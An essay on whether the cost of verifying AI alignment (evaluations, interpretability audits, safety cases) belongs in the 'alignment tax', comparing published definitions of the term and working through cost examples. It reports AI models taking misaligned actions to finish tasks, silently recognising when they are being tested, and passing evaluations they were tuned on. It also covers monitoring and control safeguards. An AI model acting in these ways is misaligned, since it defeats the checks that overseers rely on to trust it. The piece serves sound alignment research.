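# Whether the cost of verifying AI alignment belongs in the alignment tax

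## Being aligned and being known to be aligned

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers and users intend. The alignment tax is the extra money or time an aligned system takes, or the performance it loses, compared with an unaligned system of the same ability. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and spoke of "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

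A developer who insists on building an aligned system will usually also want to know whether the system is aligned. Verifying this has its own cost, sometimes a large one, and it is an open question whether the alignment tax should include it.

### The tax as a difference between two projects

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano counts an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer in fact prefers oranges, is aligned but mistaken. Teaching it more about the employer's tastes would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Conversely, a system with different aims might buy the right fruit for as long as good service suited those aims. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave the stereotypical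 bad example of a system that wants a great many paperclips in the long run, whereas humanity wants to flourish. Good conduct is therefore only indirect evidence of good aims.

Some definitions depend less on motives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, takes alignment to cover intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. That emphasis makes alignment easier to check, but not fully checkable, since nobody can watch a system in every situation it will meet.

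The alignment tax is whatever a project that tries to align its system spends or loses beyond a baseline project that builds an equally able system without trying. It may consist of wages, computing time, a later release date or a model that does its job somewhat worse. The baseline project also does some testing, because customers will not pay for a product that keeps failing, so that testing does not count toward the tax. At one extreme, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to leave a system unaligned. At the other, alignment makes the system useless, and the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. Real cases presumably fall somewhere between.

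The size of the alignment tax matters because developers can choose to avoid it. In a 2022 paper, Long Ouyang and colleagues wanted a training procedure without an alignment tax because the tax gives people an incentive to use models that are more capable but unaligned. Competition strengthens this incentive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that developers may worry about their rivals gaining power or market advantage, and may take greater risks as a result.

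*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents an economic model of the same worry. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert part of it to a task their owners never authorised. A loss that falls on everyone becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity. Investors together determine the probability of that loss, but each treats it as fixed. In one extension, owners can pay for verification, and Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise human welfare. Spending more on verification while leaving capacity unchanged may not, because wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable for the agents. The result depends on a stylised economy and is little guide to the sums at stake in a real company, but it gives a reason to doubt that firms acting separately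 will buy the amount of verification that would suit them all.

### Four situations

Whether a system is aligned is a separate question from whether the evidence gives anyone good grounds for believing it is. Carlsmith illustrates the difference in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) with an expedition into a dark cave, parts of which are covered in a slime that gives off poison gas when touched. A heat-lamp that safely melts the slime stands for progress in making AI safe, and a flashlight that shows where the slime is stands for the evaluation of risk. Extending the analogy, a tunnel free of slime is safe to walk through even if no one has shone a light down it, but a prudent explorer without a light stays out.

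The same distinction applies to costs. Building cost is what a developer spends or gives up to make a system aligned, whether or not anyone can tell that it is. Verification cost, or assurance cost, is what the developer spends or gives up to become confident that the system is aligned.

Combining the two facts gives four situations. In the table, "confirmed" means that the developer has good enough evidence of which row the system belongs in to act on it. It does not mean certainty, because there is always some residual risk, the chance of harm that remains after all the checks.

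| | Confirmed | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | Deploy, and watch for changes. | Test further, hold back, or deploy only where a hidden fault could do little harm. |
| **Misaligned** | Retrain or withdraw, unless the known fault is tolerable for the use in hand. | The same as for an aligned, unconfirmed system, because the developer cannot tell the two apart. |

A developer that has confirmed its system is aligned can release it and collect the benefits, but the confirmation may not last. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI with largely benign motivations at the start can develop widespread dangerous ones during deployment. If that is right, a developer may have to verify alignment more than once.

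A developer that confirms its system is misaligned can act on that knowledge, usually by retraining or withdrawing the system. If the fault is milder, the developer may be able to keep using the system. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes such a case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had observed that Claude Mythos Preview would sometimes take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. It judged that this did not imply a significantly elevated risk of serious harm, used the model heavily in-house and gave a limited set of customers access.

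If alignment is unconfirmed, an aligned system and a misaligned one may affect the world differently, but the developer cannot tell them apart. It is therefore sensible to treat both the same way, and an aligned system that nobody can vouch for gives its developer only part of the benefit that building it was meant to bring. Customers hesitate as well, and Casper and colleagues report that uncertainty over the reliability, security and trustworthiness of AI agents has become a barrier to adoption.

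How long a developer should stay cautious depends on what the system could do if its aims were bad. Redwood Research, which studies AI risk, does not consider current assessments critical because models at the level of Mythos Preview seem unlikely, on priors, to cause a catastrophe when deployed. A developer can also choose to deploy a system while acknowledging that the evidence of its alignment is incomplete. Under the "Bumpers" approach described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, developers largely give up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. They rely instead on perhaps half a dozen overlapping safeguards, in the hope that no model of the relevant ability could subvert all of them at once.

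### The price of finding out

Developers have three main ways of gathering and presenting the evidence that would move a system out of the unconfirmed column.

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as intended in chosen situations. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, and found that neither did.

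An interpretability audit inspects a model's internal workings for signs of aims or knowledge that its behaviour does not show. Interpretability tools revealed that in about 29% of the transcripts from its behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this down, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the possible arguments into categories. Two of these are that control measures would contain the system, and that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause harm.

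Paying for these does not guarantee an answer. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude 4.6 and noticed that the model often remarked that it might be under test. This is evaluation awareness, and it weakens the evidence because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Apollo concluded, as Casper and colleagues recount, that its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of actual alignment. Somebody had paid for the testing and the model stayed where it was, in the unconfirmed column. (UK AISI met a version of the same difficulty: every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted to.)

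A worse outcome is a misaligned system that its developer wrongly believes has been confirmed as aligned. The developer then does what the top left-hand cell of the table recommends, although the system belongs in the bottom row. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes one way this could happen. If AI agents do more and more of alignment research, much of their work will be tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and the errors could add up to a compelling but badly misleading safety assessment even if no agent intended sabotage. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, describes a more ordinary way. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes the tests, and then releases that version, has guaranteed that the released model mostly passes them, so it is no longer clear that passing is evidence of alignment.

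A careful assessment therefore has to cover the quality of the checks as well as their results. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview combined the propensities the company had observed with its confidence that those observations were reliable and complete. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's reconstruction of a later Anthropic risk report, similarly distinguishes between the expected harm from known misalignment and the chance of undetected severe misalignment.

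Building an aligned system and verifying that it is aligned are separate jobs, so the cost of one can differ between developers even when the cost of the other is the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers each build a system of the same ability for the same use. An unaligned version would cost either of them $100 million, including ordinary testing. Each spends another $10 million on alignment, and the two systems end up equally aligned. The first developer has stayed close to a training method with a long record, and its model writes out its reasoning in text that a person can follow. It needs $3 million of extra checks to be confident enough to deploy. The second has used a new method, and its model does most of its reasoning internally, which leaves little for a person to read. That developer needs $45 million of extra checks, fifteen times as much, to reach the same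 confidence.

A model can be better aligned than its predecessor and still need more new evidence of its alignment, as Mythos Preview partly illustrates. Anthropic described it as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, and still rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Greater ability and more autonomous use account for much of that rating, but evidence from earlier models had also become harder to apply. Anthropic had been able to argue that because its earlier models showed no dangerous coherent goals, a broadly similar successor probably had none either. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases.

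Developers can sometimes accept a checkability cost in advance, giving up performance or computing power to make a system easier to check. For example, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares a model at low reasoning effort with a smaller model that reasons for longer. The smaller model can reach comparable capability and is easier to monitor, but it takes more computing power to run. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a "monitorability tax".

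The question, then, is this: when a developer pays to move a system from "unconfirmed" to "confirmed", is that payment part of the alignment tax? Published wording pulls both ways, since *Alignment tax* on the Effective Altruism Forum refers to the cost of "making" an AI aligned and *Alignment Tax* on the forum LessWrong now refers to the cost of "ensuring" that it is. The two possible answers give two quantities, which can be written as shares of the baseline:

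narrow tax = building cost ÷ baseline cost

broad tax = (building cost + checkability cost + verification cost) ÷ baseline cost

In the invented example, with no checkability cost, the narrow tax is 10% for both developers. The broad tax is 13% for the first and 55% for the second. (Where no sum would buy confirmation, a prospect that *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) treats as general in open-ended use, the broad tax has no finite figure at all.)

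The choice changes how hard alignment appears to be. At 10%, it seems a company could adopt the second developer's method even with rivals close behind. At 55%, it seems most companies would refuse it without outside pressure, even though the system and the quality of the alignment work are the same in both calculations.

The choice between the narrow and broad figures also changes where money seems to be needed. Halving the second developer's building cost would save $5 million, but halving its verification cost would save $22.5 million. A funder who sees only the narrow figure would look for cheaper ways to train aligned systems, while one who sees the broad figure would put more into evaluations, interpretability tools and models whose reasoning people can read.

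## What the main definitions of the alignment tax count

Suppose a developer finishes training an aligned model, spends three more months testing it for hidden aims, finds nothing, and releases it unchanged. The broad alignment tax includes those three months, while the narrow tax leaves them out. Hardly any author addresses this case directly, so readers have to infer which tax an author means from the costs they list and the things they compare.

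### A careful project and a careless one

Yudkowsky made the comparison behind the term before the term itself appeared, on a page published in February 2017, according to the EA Forum entry's reading list. The page compares two AI projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned advanced AI. The other takes every shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky predicted that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. (Serial time is calendar time that a project cannot shorten by having more people work in parallel.) If the careless project took three years, the careful one would need at least eighteen months more. If it took ten years, the careful one would need at least two more.

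Much of the extra time goes to checking. Yudkowsky's list of causes includes longer and deeper test phases, slower approval of changes, and new components for transparency and monitoring, perhaps with a separate AI to inspect the first. Before the system did anything important, programmers would question it at length about the consequences it expected, while colleagues slowed it down to examine its internal reasoning. He also said NASA had used repeated reviews and approvals to write almost bug-free code for some projects, at a hundred times the usual cost per line.

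By this definition, the three months of clean tests count in full, but money does not count, because Yudkowsky measured only time. His 25% is a chance of success rather than a degree of confidence, so a project could in principle meet it without being able to show that it had.

Christiano compared two systems, whereas Yudkowsky had compared two projects. In the passage of his 2019 talk that Wiktionary reproduces, Christiano described a tension between having an AI "that's robustly trying to do what I want" and having one that is competent or intelligent. The tax is the gap between them. Testing the systems doesn't change the gap in competence between them. But someone who insists on alignment, to use Christiano's verb, would presumably want some proof that they had achieved it.

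The main slide of Christiano's talk, which he posted in October 2019 as *AI alignment landscape*, attaches the tax to alignment and not to competence, as the researcher Rohin Shah observed in a comment on the post. Verification appears further down the alignment branch, beside transparency and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke failures), as a way of making sure that a trained system robustly pursues its intended objective. Christiano thus treated verification as a tool for producing alignment, but he left open whether the tax includes the cost of using that tool on a finished system.

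Christiano's talk was published in April 2020 as *Current work in AI alignment*. One online abstract of it, written by an AI, defines the tax as the cost "incurred by insisting on AI systems that are aligned with human values". Christiano himself described the more modest aim of an AI trying to do what he wants, so anyone quoting him should be careful with the wording.

### "Making" and "ensuring"

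Most later readers learned the term from two community wikis, which use different verbs in their definitions. The EA Forum entry uses "making", which its editors have kept through several changes to the surrounding words. The LessWrong entry began as a copy of the EA Forum entry, and an editor introduced "ensuring" when rewriting the definition.

If the definition says "making", three months of clean tests add nothing to the tax, because the developer had already made the model. "Ensuring" is ambiguous, since it can mean either bringing something about or making certain of it. The rest of the LessWrong entry partly supports each reading. It includes developer time and computing power as well as lost performance, so testing could count. But it describes willingness to pay the tax as willingness to hold a system back until it is aligned, and doesn't mention anyone knowing that it is.

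The same text appears on the Alignment Forum. It defines the two extremes of the tax, "No Tax" and "Max Tax", by lost performance alone, and concludes that nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned AI in the No Tax case. That conclusion holds only if verification takes no time or money, or if the scale includes verification. A system that performs exactly as well as its unaligned rival but needs ten years of audits before release would count as No Tax, yet the audits would give a company a strong reason to deploy the rival.

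### Kinds of competitiveness and kinds of tax

Other authors broke the cost into parts, which makes it easier to see where verification would go. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) calls an aligned system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if its developer can create it as soon as competing developers can create theirs, or not much later.

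Kokotajlo did not mention checking. Read literally, his definitions leave out the three months of tests, because the developer had already built and created the system before they began. Monitoring a system in use would count as an operating cost. "Created" could naturally be stretched to mean "released", though, and his scenarios suggest why that matters. In one, a single AI system improves so fast that the first project to reach a certain level wins control of the future. A hundred days of testing would be ruinous there, because a project that arrives 100 days later loses even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In another, the world economy speeds up over decades, so the same delay would hardly matter.

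Two months later, Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divided competitiveness into two parts. Performance competitiveness concerns whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Training competitiveness concerns whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead. What falls under training competitiveness depends on how the training procedure is defined, and in one of the eleven proposals the procedure clearly includes a check.

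That proposal is imitative amplification with intermittent oversight. A human answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate their joint answers, then repeat the cycle with the improved model. Each time the developers update the assisting model, the human uses its help to inspect the model in training for deception or other catastrophic behaviour, using transparency tools and deliberate attempts to make it fail. Hubinger points out that the procedure could be uncompetitive if models hardly ever pass the check, for instance because training does not naturally produce models transparent enough to inspect.

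The expense he has in mind is therefore the cost of failing the inspection, which could be far larger than the inspectors' wages. Suppose each training run independently has a one-in-four chance of yielding a model that passes, a figure invented for illustration. The developer would then pay for four runs, on average, to get one usable model. Some of the failed models might be aligned but too opaque for anyone to tell. A training method that gives more readable models would remedy that, and the expense of using it would be a checkability cost.

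Hubinger is less explicit about the cost of checks in another of his proposals, which uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and then inspects the finished model. He repeats researcher Chris Olah's remark that such an inspection gives the developer a "mulligan", the chance to throw the model away and start again. His assessment of the proposal's training competitiveness covers the expense of the learning environment but not of starting again, although by his own definition a team with a lead would have to afford both.

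Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the tax itself in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). His general definition is any additional cost incurred in the process of aligning a system, and he sorts such costs into three:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback.
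- A time-to-deployment tax is the time on the calendar from a pretrained model to a "sufficiently aligned" one.

Researchers usually measure the performance tax as a drop in benchmark scores, but Leike preferred to ask how much extra computing power the aligned model needs, when it is running, to win the lost performance back:

performance tax = (computing power the aligned model needs to match the baseline ÷ computing power the baseline uses) − 1

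A model can improve its performance with "best-of-2", in which it writes two answers and keeps the better one. This doubles the computing power, so a model that always needs it has a tax of 100%. Leike's second example, a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, does not fit this rule. He gives its tax as 40%, but over ten tasks the model writes one answer for each of nine tasks and four for the tenth. That makes thirteen answers to the baseline's ten, so the tax is 30%. The 40% wrongly includes the one answer that the baseline also writes for the tenth task.

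The formula leaves out the cost of verification, though that cost could be measured in the same unit. OpenAI's "monitorability tax" is also measured in computing power, as the extra amount used for the same level of ability.

Leike's scheme counts checking as part of the time alignment takes. He lists the steps that turned a pretrained model into InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, from collecting prompts to running human evaluations. These steps took about nine months for GPT-3, though by the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months. He separately estimates InstructGPT's development tax at roughly 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, but does not name evaluation among the expenses he lists.

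Leike would probably count the three months of clean tests, at least as delay. But the human evaluations he describes elsewhere in the post recorded which of two models' answers people preferred, which is very different from searching for hidden aims. He also expected that once models did tasks that people struggle to judge, developers would want AI help with the evaluation. The infrastructure for that was still being built when he wrote the post.

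Leike's division is useful because the three taxes matter in different settings. He thought a performance tax of even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market. It matters much less for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to compete for customers. If the computing power for that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a tax of 1,000% raises the figure only to 11%. Delay still matters there because alignment research has to keep pace with AI capabilities, so a slow evaluation can be a serious problem even where a large loss of performance is not.

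### Assurance inside alignment, and a tax that varies with risk

Verification is more clearly part of alignment in a 2023 survey of alignment research by Jiaming Ji and colleagues. They divide the field into forward alignment, which trains systems to be aligned, and backward alignment, which gathers evidence about whether they are and governs their use. Backward alignment includes evaluation and interpretability, which they group under "assurance". This division of the field does not define an alignment tax, but if alignment consists of both halves, its cost would naturally be the cost of both. "Making an AI aligned" would then include much of what the plain sense of "making" leaves out.

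Owen Cotton-Barratt gave up the single figure altogether. In two posts of October 2024, both in the LessWrong entry's list of further reading, he treated the required tax as a function. For a technology of a given capability, there is some amount that people must have invested in safety to keep the risk within a given limit. With both investments measured in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months, his idea amounts to this:

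safety tax at capability C and tolerated risk r = safety investment required at C and r ÷ investment in capability

A tax of 10% means spending a dollar on safety for every ten on capability. How the required tax changes as the technology advances depends on the problem. Error-correcting codes more or less solved the problem of noisy signals, and applying them then cost little. Computer security never reaches that point, because every advance in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them. Each level of tolerated risk has its own curve showing the required tax as the technology advances. When people understand a problem poorly, as may be true of AI, the curves are far apart. They may move closer as work proceeds, but that depends partly on whether people can recognise that they have dealt with the problem.

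Cotton-Barratt did not itemise the spending, so his definition includes verification by implication. The implication is fairly strong in his second post, where he said the required investment would vary with how confident people want to be in safety. In the same post, he expected the tax to fall for very advanced systems, partly because well-designed ones would need little oversight to check that they were still thinking safely. He guessed that the tax would peak earlier, with mildly to moderately superintelligent AI.

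### From a cost to a lost score

In machine learning, the term came to mean something much narrower. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces this use to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, and describes the tax as aligned models being weaker than raw or unaligned ones. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* (2022), a blog post, quotes two encouraging early results. OpenAI could recover most of the performance that InstructGPT lost in training. Anthropic found severe taxes in small models, but training on human feedback improved its models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters when they were given no worked examples, and they did as well as before when given a few. Anthropic called such gains "alignment bonuses".

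The same post also uses the term more broadly, to include the tests a careful developer might run before deployment and the delay they might cause. It imagines a team telling its boss that a system will be a year late because they want to isolate and study it. The post also raises an objection to the benchmark results. If training on human feedback provides no safety worth mentioning, then calling its side effects an alignment tax is a category error. This is a problem for any such figure, because a lower score counts as an alignment tax only if the training produced some alignment, and a developer would have to pay for verification to find out whether it did.

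Later papers turned the phenomenon into a formula. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) it is

alignment tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests. Nothing a developer does after safety training can alter the result unless it alters the model, so the three months of clean tests add exactly zero. Much of the building cost disappears as well. The wages of the people who wrote the training data and the computing power for the training are nowhere in the subtraction, which makes this figure narrower than the narrow tax. The baseline has also changed, from a rival project that skipped alignment to the developer's own model at an earlier stage.

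Versions of the formula differ. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only reasoning ability and sets the tax at zero when the score holds steady or improves, so it cannot record a bonus like Anthropic's. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a phenomenon in which safety training "will inevitably" sacrifice general performance, but Anthropic's larger models are a counterexample.

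The experiments behind these definitions involve checking. For *Safety Tax* (2025), researchers trained models that reason at length before answering on either of two safety datasets. After five passes through the data, the models gave fewer harmful responses but reasoned less accurately. The researchers had to measure harmfulness to learn that the training had worked, but they report the tax as the loss of accuracy alone, without the cost of that measurement.

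A drop in score is still worth knowing about, and it can be large. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports eight training runs of a method that teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. The drop varied widely by task, which a single average across tasks would have hidden. The average score fell by 0.55 on an information extraction task, by 3.52 on a task involving JSON (a structured data format), and by 30.16 on a routing task, which came out worst in every run.

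The missing costs matter when researchers draw conclusions about adoption. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines whether a model behaves better when its early training data include more text about well-behaved AI. Average benchmark performance fell by 2–4 percentage points, which the paper calls a "minimal safety tax" and not obviously large enough to justify forgoing the method. That is reasonable as a statement about performance. But a company deciding whether to rely on the method would also have to find out whether the better behaviour was genuine and would last, and the benchmark figure does not measure the cost of doing so.

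The term probably narrowed largely for convenience, though this is a guess. A researcher who has a model from before and after safety training can run the same benchmarks on both, but few people outside a large developer could estimate what its audits or delays cost. The broader sense still appears in writing about competition. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build human-level AI, discusses safety testing under the heading of the alignment tax and describes the tax as "a computational and temporal burden" on development. In its model, testing helps determine whether the winner of the race gets a valuable asset or a catastrophe.

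The table gives the most natural reading of each definition. "Undecided" means that the wording supports either answer.

| Definition | What it counts | Is verification included? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2017) | Extra calendar time for a careful project | Yes, as time |
| Christiano (2019) | Competence given up by insisting on alignment | Undecided |
| EA Forum entry | Cost of "making" an AI aligned | No, on the plain sense of "making" |
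| LessWrong entry | Developer time, computing power and performance spent on "ensuring" alignment | Undecided; its two extremes leave verification out |
| Kokotajlo (2020) | Performance, cost to build or operate, date of creation | Only monitoring in use, unless "created" means "released" |
| Hubinger (2020) | Affordability of training; usefulness of the result | Yes, where a check is part of the training procedure |
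| Leike (2022) | Lost performance, development expense, delay | Yes, as delay; undecided as expense |
| Ji and colleagues (2023) | No tax defined; alignment covers training, assurance and governance | Yes, if the tax is the cost of alignment in their sense |
| Cotton-Barratt (2024) | Safety investment required at a given capability and tolerated risk | Yes, by implication |
| *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* and similar papers | Benchmark score lost in safety training | No, and most building cost is left out too |
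| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) | Computing power and time spent on safety | Yes |

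## Reasons to count verification in the tax and reasons to keep it apart

Published definitions of the alignment tax don't specify whether it includes verification, so the choice has to depend on how the figure will be used. Someone forecasting whether companies will adopt a safe method needs a different number from someone deciding which research would make that method cheaper. Most of the arguments on either side work well for only one of these purposes.

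### What a developer can insist on

Christiano described the tax as the cost of insisting on alignment. A developer that insists on alignment refuses to release a system that lacks it. But the developer cannot observe a system's aims directly and must rely on evidence about them. If both premises are true, the cost of insisting on alignment includes the cost of obtaining that evidence.

The same holds for a company that gets its model from someone else. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the economics of delegation to AI, points out that an organisation cannot tell how well aligned a pre-trained model is without further information. A buyer that cares about alignment has to pay for that information or trust someone else who has paid for it.

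A developer might reply that it insists only on using the best known alignment method, so it can release the resulting system without verifying it and bear only the cost of building it. Hospitals similarly sterilise scalpels by a fixed procedure without testing each one for bacteria, but they can do this because other people first tested the procedure thoroughly. No alignment method has yet earned that kind of trust for the most capable systems. If one did, developers could share the cost of verifying the method and each spend less on verifying its own system, but verification would still cost something.

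### Whether anyone would deploy an unconfirmed system

A method can be easy to apply but hard to check. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) gives an extreme theoretical example. The alignment step is efficient to compute, but the original system contains a trap disguised by random-looking behaviour, and checking whether the trap survived takes a lot of computation. Because the system was designed specifically to be hard to check, the proof is weak evidence about ordinary models. Evaluation awareness is a more practical reason to expect the same pattern.

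Suppose, for illustration, that a method adds 2% to the cost of a system and that verifying the result would add another 80%. If the tax excludes verification, it is 2%, and a reader would conclude that almost any company could afford the method. But if nobody would use the system without verification, that conclusion is badly wrong, and the tax should have been given as 82%.

The premise that nobody would deploy an unverified system is weak. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy with two costs. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the work does not fall as quickly, because it depends on human time and experience. AI first caught on in chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. As the gap between the two costs widens, more tasks become cheap to automate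 but too expensive to verify, and the paper concludes that deploying unverified systems then becomes "privately rational". A firm keeps the gains, while much of the risk falls on other people.

This is a theoretical model, not a survey of what firms do, but it is enough to put the premise in doubt. In the invented example, a developer willing to skip the checks faces a cost of 2% and will probably accept it.

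That matters for the main practical use of the tax, predicting whether developers will choose the aligned system. Leike objected to alignment taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* because they hinder adoption: high costs discourage investment, and each day of delay loses sales to customers who would have paid for the unaligned model. Verification takes money and time just as training does, so it seems a forecast has to include it. But the forecast should include only the verification the developer would buy, which may be much less than it would need to be confident that the system is aligned.

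How much verification a developer buys depends partly on rules and rivals. Leike thought that companies in a highly competitive market could not afford significant taxes unless somebody enforced universal standards. In *Theory of the Firm*, the economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) made a related argument about the cost of keeping managers in line, which was that competition will not eliminate a firm whose competitors all bear costs at least as high. If a regulator demanded the 80% of checks from every developer, the checks would be part of the price, but skipping them would no longer give a rival an advantage. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that would make firms bear more of the rare, severe losses they cause, which would also make skipping checks less attractive. Without such pressure, the narrow figure is often the better forecast, though the broad figure is still useful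 as a measure of what it would cost to adopt the method responsibly.

### What checking changes

The simplest objection to counting verification is that the alignment tax is the cost of making a system aligned, and a test that doesn't change a model can't make it aligned. This is correct for a single model, but less clearly so for a developer that rejects the models that fail.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a training method produces an aligned model 80% of the time, and that an audit passes every aligned model and catches three-quarters of the misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, all 80 aligned ones pass, as do 5 of the 20 misaligned ones. The developer releases these 85 models, so the audit raises the aligned share of released models from 80% to 94% without changing any of them. A better training method could have achieved the same increase, and its cost would have counted as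 a building cost, so it would be odd to leave the audit's cost out of the tax.

The objection still holds if the developer would have released the model unchanged whatever the tests found, because the tests then do nothing to make the model more aligned.

### What disappears in a single figure

A combined total doesn't show which cost needs to come down. Suppose one method adds $40 million in building costs and $5 million in verification costs, while another adds $5 million for building and $40 million for verification. Both add $45 million, but the first needs cheaper training, while the second needs better evaluations or more readable models.

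The two costs can also move in opposite directions. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) studies calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and concludes that "better models are harder to audit". Miscalibration becomes harder to detect as errors become rarer. If an auditor wants the margin of error to shrink in proportion to the error rate, halving that rate roughly quadruples the number of answers to check in a random sample. If the auditor can choose which questions to ask, the number only doubles. The paper does not cover hidden aims, but something similar seems plausible for them, since a developer needs more tests to catch a model that misbehaves less often. A combined figure might then stay flat for years while training became cheaper and checking more expensive.

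Subtracting gains from costs causes a worse problem. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a blog post, argues that some alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, make systems more capable. If such a technique brings a gain worth $10 million and verifying the result costs $10 million, the combined tax is zero. By the reasoning of the LessWrong entry, nobody then has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. But a developer who uses the technique and skips verification is $10 million better off than one who verifies, and the combined figure hides this strong incentive.

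One commenter on the post preferred to ignore methods whose benefits offset their drawbacks and to apply the term "alignment tax" only to the rest. Another distinguished several things that people might call the alignment tax, including the extra difficulty of building safe advanced AI and the average amount by which alignment work makes AI less useful. The commenter noted that alignment work could make AI more useful on average even if safe AI remained harder to build than dangerous AI.

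These are good reasons to show the parts of the tax separately, but not to leave any out, because they can still be added up.

### A cost that depends on who is checking

People use the alignment tax to compare methods, so it seems the figure should depend only on the method. But the cost of verification also depends on who is checking. Suppose an aligned model always passes a kind of test, while a misaligned model passes one time in three, independently each time. Each pass then triples the odds that the model is aligned. The table shows how many passes in a row a developer would need under these invented assumptions.

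| Initial belief that the model is aligned | Passes needed for 95% confidence | Passes needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 5 |

The model and the method are the same throughout, but the most demanding developer runs five times as many tests as the least demanding one.

This counts against calling verification cost a property of the method, but building cost also depends on the standard the project has to meet. Yudkowsky's careful project needed a better than 25% chance of success, and Leike's delay lasted until a model was "sufficiently aligned". Economists have long counted costs that vary with the people involved. Jensen and Meckling expected the cost of delegating to a manager to depend on the manager's tastes and on how hard the manager's performance is to measure.

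A better response is to set the standard in advance, as Cotton-Barratt did by specifying a tolerated risk, and to state the initial belief. Developers with different initial beliefs will still arrive at different totals, but readers can see why.

### A check that finds a fault

Verification has value even when it reveals a dangerous fault, because a developer that finds the fault before release can avoid the harm. On this view, the money spent on verification buys information and does not belong in the alignment tax.

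The harm that verification prevents is not a good reason to leave its cost out of the alignment tax. Building an aligned system also prevents harm, and nobody subtracts that benefit from the tax. If preventing harm were a reason to exclude a cost, the cost of building an aligned system would be excluded too, and nothing would be left in the tax.

The value of a check limits how much it is sensible to spend on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) borrows a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb on information security. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. It is uncertain whether those assumptions suit misaligned AI, but the result shows why it matters whose loss is counted. If a fault has an expected cost of $10 million to the developer and $90 million to everyone else,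 the limit is $3.7 million for the developer alone and $37 million for society. A $20 million check might be well worth it for society, but a developer that looked only at its own losses would refuse to buy it, because it would pay the full price however much outsiders benefited.

### One total with separate lines

A middle position is to list building cost, checkability cost and verification cost separately and then add them. This preserves the total a responsible developer would face and shows which kind of research could reduce it. Leike's scheme also has separate lines, but it divides the tax into lost performance, expense and delay, so the costs of training and testing can appear on the same line.

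Separate lines still leave two problems. People tend to quote totals without their parts, so any gain in ability should be listed separately, not subtracted from the cost of verification. The lines may also cover different periods. Leike noted that most of InstructGPT's development cost did not depend on the size of the model, and that OpenAI could later reuse much of the data and code. But checks can go out of date. In Wang's analysis, a calibration check expires once the model has drifted beyond the margin of error, which takes months in medical AI and hours in financial trading. An account that adds a one-off cost to a recurring one therefore has to specify the period it covers.

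### The comparison with agency cost

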